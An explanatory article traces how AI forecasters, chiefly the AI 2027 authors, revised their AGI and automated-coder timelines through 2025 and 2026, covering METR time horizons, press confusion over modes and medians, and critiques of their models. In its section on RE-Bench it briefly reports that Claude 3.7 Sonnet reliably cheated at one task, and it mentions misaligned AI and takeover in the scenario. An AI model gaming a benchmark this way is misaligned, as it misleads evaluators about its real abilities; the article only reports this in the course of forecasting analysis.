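# How AI safety researchers and forecasters revised their AGI timelines after the 2025 slowdown claims

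## What an AGI timeline is, and what happened in 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. AI safety researchers have made such forecasts for years, and in 2025 their forecasts shifted a good deal, growing shorter early in the year and then longer. After OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5 on 7 August, many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled, and several well-known forecasters of early AGI moved their dates later. By November 2026 some of the same forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Tracking who changed their minds, and by how much, requires a few definitions, because press coverage of the revisions confused several of them.

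### A timeline is a spread of dates

A full AGI timeline is a probability distribution that divides 100% among the possible arrival dates, usually with some left for "never". The public mostly sees a single number taken from it. Here is an invented example of how a full timeline might look at the start of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
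| 2028 | 12% | 37% |
| 2029 | 9% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 74% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 89% |
| After 2050, or never | 11% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is about halfway through 2030. The two are about three years apart because the probability is concentrated in the early years and then declines over decades. So this forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still give an 83% chance that it won't arrive that year.

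Forecasters call a change of probability in response to evidence an update, and the passage of time alone can cause one. If 2026 ends without AGI, the forecaster removes the first row and scales the remaining 92% back up to 100%. The new median is the date by which half of that 92%, or 46 of the old percentage points, has accumulated, counting from the start of 2027. That date is the end of 2030, half a year later than the old median, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2026.

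Real timelines have the same lopsided shape. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a system that outdoes its best engineers at coding. Every version of its models had 2027 among the most likely years. Nikola Jurkovic's own median was 2028, Eli Lifland's was 2030, and that of three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033. These later dates are all-things-considered forecasts, which are personal estimates that start from a model's output and adjust for what the model leaves out. By December, Lifland was forecasting a slightly different coding milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% date is therefore five years before his median, while his 90% date is more than fifty years after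 it.

Published timelines also come with conditions that headlines tend to omit. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by companies, and no serious supply chain disruption. They also forecast when the system would first exist inside a company, which may be some time before the public can use it.

### Which milestone the date refers to

The AI Futures Project, the small organisation where Lifland works, largely stopped using "AGI" as a precise term. It forecasts a series of narrower milestones instead, four of which are relevant here.

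The April 2025 forecasts used the superhuman coder (SC) as their milestone. To have one, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, on 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Since December 2025 the project has preferred the Automated Coder (AC), which has looser speed and cost requirements and so should come first. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the AC as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

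Both milestones concern coding only. A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do the coding and also match the best human researchers at research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the test as roughly whether a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those unrelated to AI research. The project's concrete threshold is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology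 company. When the project's forecasters give a date for "AGI", they usually mean TED-AI.

The milestones come in the order AC, SC, SAR, TED-AI, so "automated coding in 2030" refers to the first and "AGI in 2030" to the last. The time between them depends on how much AI that writes all the code would speed up the rest of AI research, which nobody knows. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, a further step past TED-AI, would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Under those odds, if automated coding arrived in 2030, AGI might follow the year after or not until well into the 2030s.

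People outside the project use other milestones. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave dates for the full automation of AI research and development, which is close to SAR and well short of TED-AI. Comparing his dates with someone else's "AGI" median without correcting for this difference would make him seem to expect AGI sooner than he did.

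### METR's time horizon

Many of the forecasts lean on one measurement, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the humans needed:

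p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%, and it is always shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long GPT-5 can run unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times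 assume someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or new hire, and an experienced employee would often need less time for the same work.

The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. METR first estimated it at about seven months, based on models released since 2019. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would double to 4 hours 34 minutes in March 2026. If the doubling time is four months, it would reach that length in December 2025.

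The difference between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time adds up over several doublings. GPT-5's time horizon would have to grow 73-fold, a little over six doublings, to reach tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours). That would take until early 2029 at seven months per doubling, or until autumn 2027 at four. A forecaster who thinks automated coding requires roughly the ability to do month-long tasks can therefore shift their forecast by a year and a half just by changing their estimate of the recent trend.

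The recent doubling time of AI time horizons was hard to estimate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that it may have shortened to four months during 2024. Writing after GPT-5, Greenblatt put it at about 185 days for 2024, 135 days for 2025 and 210 days over the longer history, and thought the fast 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when one model came out. Estimates for single years will vary because only a handful of leading models come out each year.

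In a note on the limitations of its time horizon measure, METR (2026) gave the usual error as about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The trend, which is what forecasters mostly extrapolate, looks more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, a steady doubling time need not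 mean steady progress. METR also warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### From o1 to November 2026

Timelines began to shorten with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1 and then o3, in late 2024 and early 2025. They were far better than earlier models at mathematics and code. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the mood changed quickly, both inside and outside the AI companies. Company heads began to talk of AGI arriving within a few years.

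In April 2025, two texts appeared that readers have contrasted ever since. One was AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. In its dated episodes, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in 2027, uses it to automate AI research, and sets off an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can follow. The story has two alternative endings, which Lifland discusses along with misaligned AI and AI takeover in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast. Because a scenario has to follow one path, the team chose a year near the mode of their forecasts, the single most likely year. Their median forecasts were later, which many readers missed.

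The other text was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expected AI to change the world over decades, as earlier technologies had.

On 7 May 2025, before GPT-5 was released, Lifland changed the April forecast's models in response to feedback, which moved their dates for the superhuman coder about two years later. GPT-5's disappointing launch therefore does not explain every shift to later dates that year.

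GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and two claims circulated through the autumn. The first, which Wiblin associates with journalists and academics, was that GPT-5 was a failure and AI progress had more or less stopped. He thought this was plainly wrong. The second, much milder claim came from forecasters, who still expected AGI, but a few years later than they had at the start of the year. Wiblin attributes this change largely to doubts about reasoning models. Much of their improvement came from letting them think for longer, which is expensive to repeat, and their skill at mathematics and code had not carried over to messier tasks such as booking a flight. He was not confident in this argument, because AI companies had so far always found something new to scale up when the old method stopped producing gains. At the end of December, the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates for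 full coding automation.

Timelines began to shorten again soon afterwards. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their Automated Coder forecasts more than a year earlier, after coding progressed faster than they had expected. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described their timelines as "slightly shorter". The change in the November update was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and all the update's authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

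Some others in the AI safety community disagreed. This community consists of researchers, forecasters and writers who study how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Some work at nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, others work on safety teams inside AI companies, and a fair number just write blogs or post on forums such as LessWrong. The community has no membership list and has never had a single forecast. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published three median forecasts for the same milestone, and the earliest and latest were five years apart. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the move towards shorter timelines in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, but worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

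## How the AI 2027 authors' forecasts moved, 2025 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast when AGI will arrive for years, often publicly, so their changes of mind are easier to trace than most people's. In January 2026, Lifland compiled their forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* because he thought press coverage had garbled their views. The table below adds the project's later updates. All dates are medians, "AGI" means TED-AI, and a dash means no forecast is on record for that month. From 2026 the milestone varies between rows, so dates are comparable only when they are for the same milestone.

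| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AGI | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
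| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote only that these medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

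Many of the entries give only a year, which Lifland plotted as the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, from mid-2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved three and a half years later, from mid-2031 to January 2035. Each shift could be off by about half a year, since "2028" might have meant January or December. Lifland's median also seems to move six months earlier between November 2025 and January 2026, but this may be an artifact of the convention, since he may have meant the same date both times.

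Lifland made more than half of his total change before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, moving his median two years later. Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February. He has moved it another two and a half years later since April, all after GPT-5 came out.

Over a longer period, both men's timelines had mostly shortened. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by mid-2024, so his 2025 revisions returned him to where he had been about eighteen months earlier. Kokotajlo went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. The 2070 figure was reconstructed from a 30% chance he had given for 2040, and the 2030 figure referred to a "point of no return", which may not be the same as AGI.

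### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were preparing for their April forecast. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research engineering tasks, then added time for the parts of the job that the benchmark left out. Kokotajlo suspected that recent events, especially the slowdown in pretraining, had made him receptive to this argument. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

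Lifland, by contrast, had shortened his median AGI forecast from 2032 to 2031 by April, because two versions of the same forecast's model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. He set his own median for that milestone later, at 2030, in case the model was flawed or missing something, then added a year to reach AGI.

In July he moved his forecast to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift", meaning that AI tools can slow programmers down. He was probably thinking of a METR trial published that month, in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI.

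Kokotajlo's August revision has the clearest link to GPT-5 of any change in the record. He posted that he had discussed timelines with Greenblatt the day before, that he broadly agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's views, and that his own median was around the end of 2029. Greenblatt had just written up how GPT-5 and the rest of 2025 had changed his forecast. Kokotajlo gave little reasoning of his own in the post, so it is hard to tell how much of his year-and-a-half shift came from GPT-5 and how much from the other things Greenblatt discussed.

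Lifland's move to 2035 in November came from early results of the model that the project published in December. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), modeling improvements since April had pushed the team's median for full coding automation back by roughly three to five years. Most of that came from better modeling of how AI automates AI research, and it changed their views more than the year's new evidence did. Lifland still adjusted the model's results. In January his date for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's. His date for AGI was a year and a half earlier, because the model did not include AI's help with hardware research and the wider economy.

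Lifland had found faults in one model and then built another, so he would have had reason to revise his dates even if GPT-5 had impressed everyone. It would be mostly wrong to read his revisions as expert testimony that AI progress had stalled, though someone following the slowdown debate in late 2025 could easily have done so. That reading fits Kokotajlo better, since he did think events were running behind the scenario.

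### The November post and the January headlines

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. He said the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". His usual forecast had become around 2030, with lots of uncertainty.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had criticised the scenario as fiction when it came out, presented this as a retraction. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, had seen the news and was angry at having been told a false story. The scenario had attracted attention in Washington, and Vice President JD Vance had apparently referred to it in an interview that May. Marcus argued that the United States had built its AI policy, and was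 rebuilding much of its economy, around a belief in imminent AGI that nobody had properly justified. He also thought such scenarios served as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could raise more money if investors believed AGI was close.

Marcus added that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Taken literally, this was about right, since a median around 2030 implies a little less than an even chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The revision also mattered for policy, because it moved Kokotajlo's median from 2028, his April estimate, to after Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But Marcus went on to state flatly that AGI was not coming in that term and never had been. Kokotajlo's forecast didn't support that claim, because a median of 2030 with wide uncertainty still leaves a substantial chance of AGI by January 2029.

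On 22 November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027*, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario and that their medians had been somewhat later.

The note did not prevent further confusion. In early January 2026, after the new model came out, the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* similarly reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", with superintelligence in 2034. In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?") repeated these dates and credited the Guardian. Despite its headline, the Irish Examiner article noted further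 down that the new forecast gave no date for humanity's destruction.

In its reply, AI Futures Project named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and also faulted the Washington Post. It objected that some of them implied the authors had once been confident about 2027. It also objected that the coverage compared two different kinds of number. The old figure, 2027, was the mode, or most likely year, while the new one was the model's output with every input set to its median value, which can differ substantially from the model's median forecast.

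Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so setting both to their medians gives a total of four. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take ten years or more, so the median for the whole project is ten years. To find the median, a forecaster has to run the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and take the middle result.

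The reports also attributed the new dates to Kokotajlo, but they came from Lifland's inputs, which the project's website used by default. In January, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, so the "early 2030s" in stories about Kokotajlo's change of mind matched Lifland's forecast. The website had labelled the inputs as Lifland's, but the project still switched the default to Kokotajlo's.

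On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Newspapers correctly reported that he now expected AGI later, but they overstated the size of the change.

### Whether the title invited the mistake

An obvious objection is that people who didn't want to be associated with 2027 shouldn't have put it in the title, and some of the evidence supports this. In its introduction, AI 2027 called the scenario the authors' "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like and gave predictive accuracy as its goal. The note about modes and medians appeared more than seven months after publication. In its correction, the project conceded that comparing the figures was "tricky" because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

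In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published when the scenario came out, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began but had since slipped to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, and because "it would be annoying to change".

However, Alexander's post shows that the authors were open about this from the start. He wrote that he and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. The Irish Examiner's article made the faulty comparison even though it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

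Lifland said on AXRP that the team wanted to write a scenario that played events all the way through because they didn't think any good ones existed. Such a scenario needs dates, but the team could have left the date out of the title, so the retort is fair to that extent. The title explains why so many people thought the team had predicted AGI in 2027, but not why journalists attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo or mistook one run of a model for its median.

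Readers who understood that 2027 was a mode still disagreed about what kind of mode it was. In a LessWrong discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one commenter said the scenario was faster than the authors' mode. One of the authors replied that it was faster than their median but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. Another reader understood the authors to have built the story by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and objected that a path made this way tends to finish too early.

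The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each of two stages has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. One year is the most likely length for each stage, but the most likely total is four years, at 33%, and the chance of finishing in two is only 16%. Adding up the most likely length of each stage gives a total that is much too short, because any stage can be delayed.

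The author replied that by "mode" he had meant only the most likely year for the milestone to arrive, which is a different quantity. This is a good defence of the year in the title, but it doesn't answer the objection to the scenario's month-by-month path. The authors say they wrote the scenario one period at a time, from start to end. Reality should be expected to fall somewhat behind a scenario written this way, so Kokotajlo's November post was weaker evidence against their overall forecast than it sounded.

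### Back towards 2027

The forecasts started moving earlier again within three months of the newspaper stories. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland shortened his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues gave concerned METR's time horizons. METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend, and new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

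Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from about three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. A threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling it brings the date forward by roughly six months, which is a good part of his revision.

Other evidence pointed the same way. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. Some researchers at AI companies whom the authors respected still expected automated AI research sooner than the authors did, although the authors gave this little weight. The scenario had also been fairly accurate so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At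 65% of that pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this somewhat.

In August Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave January 2029. The percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published with these medians show that Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed much more about how long the milestone might take if something went wrong than about how soon it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. But Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, whereas Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

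Kokotajlo had become more confident because he got nearly the same date by extrapolating from time horizons, from AI company revenue, and from how much AI was speeding up programmers. Comparing the pace of events with AI 2027 also gave a similar date. The AI Futures Project admitted that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. If they did, the agreement is weaker evidence, since the same person chose the inputs for all three extrapolations.

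Lifland was more cautious. He pointed out that his April 2025 forecast of a superhuman coder in 2030 now looked better than the model's forecast of December 2028. He again allowed extra time for unknown mistakes, though less than before because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Halstead likewise found the model overconfident, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

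The August dates are hard to compare with earlier ones. The authors realised they had never settled whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if progress went as fast as was technically feasible. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had assumed there would be none. From August they all forecast the case without slowdowns. This clarification could account for part of the apparent change since 2025, but the published medians don't show how much.

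The authors updated their forecasts again on 10 November 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, and this moved the dates much further. Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030, according to a post of his that Zvi quotes. Both were now in 2027. The authors' probabilities that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In January, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had been December 2030 and Lifland's January 2035, so in ten months the team had more than reversed the lengthening of 2025.

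Zvi complained that many people were only now making updates they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their work was going. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam disagreed with the direction of the updates, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google showed that AI could handle only much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied, and that the gap was growing.

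METR's estimates surprised Lifland and colleagues, who took them to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. They listed several possible explanations for the miss but could not settle on one.

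## The forecasting models behind the AI 2027 authors' revisions

The model that missed in November 2026 was the AI Futures Project's second. Lifland and Jurkovic had built the first for AI 2027 in April 2025, and Lifland pushed his dates back that year mostly because of flaws found in it. In 2026, the forecast dates became earlier, mostly because of new inputs to the second model.

### Extending the time horizon

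The April 2025 forecast used two methods, and the simpler one extended METR's trend. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and calculated how long the trend would take to reach it. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because AI companies may have better models in-house than the public ones METR tested. Finally, they shortened the timeline to account for AI helping with AI research.

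Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of working time. Lifland estimated ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought AI that could fairly reliably do six-month projects in a real company should be able to automate coding. But METR's tasks lack some of the difficulties of real work, especially poor feedback, and METR timed people who were new to the code and not always experts. So he guessed that six months of real work might correspond to ten years on METR's scale.

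If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and T is the doubling time. Both forecasters used a T of 4.5 months, which lies between METR's figures of seven months for the period since 2019 and three and a half months for the period since 2024.

Lifland gave this constant growth only a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave it 50%. They gave 45% and 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to a slower one. They argued that, for people at least, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. On the faster curve, n doublings take

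t = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

months, instead of n × T.

Lifland's ten working years come to 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double 16.3 times. This takes 73 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling and 37 months on the faster curve. The table gives the resulting dates for both forecasters, counted from March 2025 and excluding all other adjustments.

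| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The choice of curve moves Lifland's date by three years and Jurkovic's by 16 months. Lifland also requires a horizon 80 times longer than Jurkovic does, which makes his date 28 months later on the constant curve but only about eight months later on the faster one.

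The faster curve has another odd property, which is easier to see with the formula turned around:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T)^(−6.58)

After 45 months, the bracketed term reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With these inputs, that happens in December 2028, regardless of the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It was meant to list each difference between METR's tasks and real work, instead of using a ten-year requirement to account for them all.

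The method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, also from METR. Human experts get up to eight hours on each task. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They estimated when AI would reach an average score of 1.5 on the other five, about what they thought the best human could score. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would separate such a system from a superhuman coder. Their median estimates, and those of the FutureSearch forecasters, were as follows.

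| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects, at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
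| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, although adding medians gives only a rough total when the estimates are lopsided. The first two rows rely on METR's trend, and the row on speed and cost relies on how quickly AI has been getting cheaper. Lifland and Jurkovic had less data for the other rows and estimated them much less rigorously. The professional forecasters gave the shortest estimate for the first row and the longest for all the others. They thought AI might struggle without quick feedback, partly because AI agents had checked their scores on RE-Bench far more often than human experts did.

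Both forecasters assumed that progress would speed up from its 2024 pace as AI helped with the research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic's median was 5.5. Both had the speedup build gradually until AI reached that level. A rerun of Lifland's version without any help from AI put the median date four years later.

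### The corrections of 2025

Lifland's update, dated 7 May, changed both methods, following suggestions from Peter Johnson. It moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest correction was for diminishing returns. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so the same effort produces less and less progress. In the April code, if AI doubled the speed of research, software went on improving twice as fast forever. Correcting this added 13 months to the time-horizon median and eight to the benchmarks-and-gaps median.

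On 19 June, soon after the update appeared on the website, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) published a much harsher assessment, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It objected to the model's structure more than to its inputs, and mainly to the faster curve. Because that curve becomes infinite at a fixed time, the starting horizon barely matters. A Reddit user had replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

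METR's 11 data points were also too few to justify the curve. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

The forecast's use of RE-Bench also had problems. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which suggested that AI would score 1.5 during 2026. But they had to guess the curve's ceiling, and the simulation didn't use the result; it used date ranges the forecasters had entered by hand. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table. A widely shared chart of "AI 2027's prediction" had not come from the model.

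Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the chart was unrepresentative and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. He also dropped one of his arguments for the faster curve, after titotal showed that the argument, if valid, counted against that curve. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes but didn't accept the conclusion. In their view, nobody can forecast AGI from data alone, and publishing a model full of guesses at least lets other people see them. The corrected versions still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland wrote that even someone who ruled out the faster curve entirely should put that chance above 10%.

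Lifland and titotal continued to disagree about the curve. Lifland argued that it made the most sense at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. titotal answered that, under the curve, AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump. Computing power, data and staff could not grow that fast, and the model counted AI's help with research separately.

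titotal was right that the data didn't select the curve, so the early dates depended heavily on the forecasters' judgment. This doesn't show that the dates were too early, only that the graphs gave them less support than readers might have assumed. Another response, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Lifland conceded that readers could have come away with the wrong impression, and in December he added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

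The model's most consequential error was behind a criticism that Lifland said he hadn't had time to examine. titotal had run the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Lifland's later notes describe a bug that would explain this. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder, the code should have taken the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and added 1 to get a speed of 1.87 at the halfway point. Instead it took the geometric mean of the full values, 1.1 and 8.5, and got 3.06. When run backwards, the faulty formula makes past progress look too slow because it can fall below 1, which the intended formula never does. The bug had made the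 median about nine months too early.

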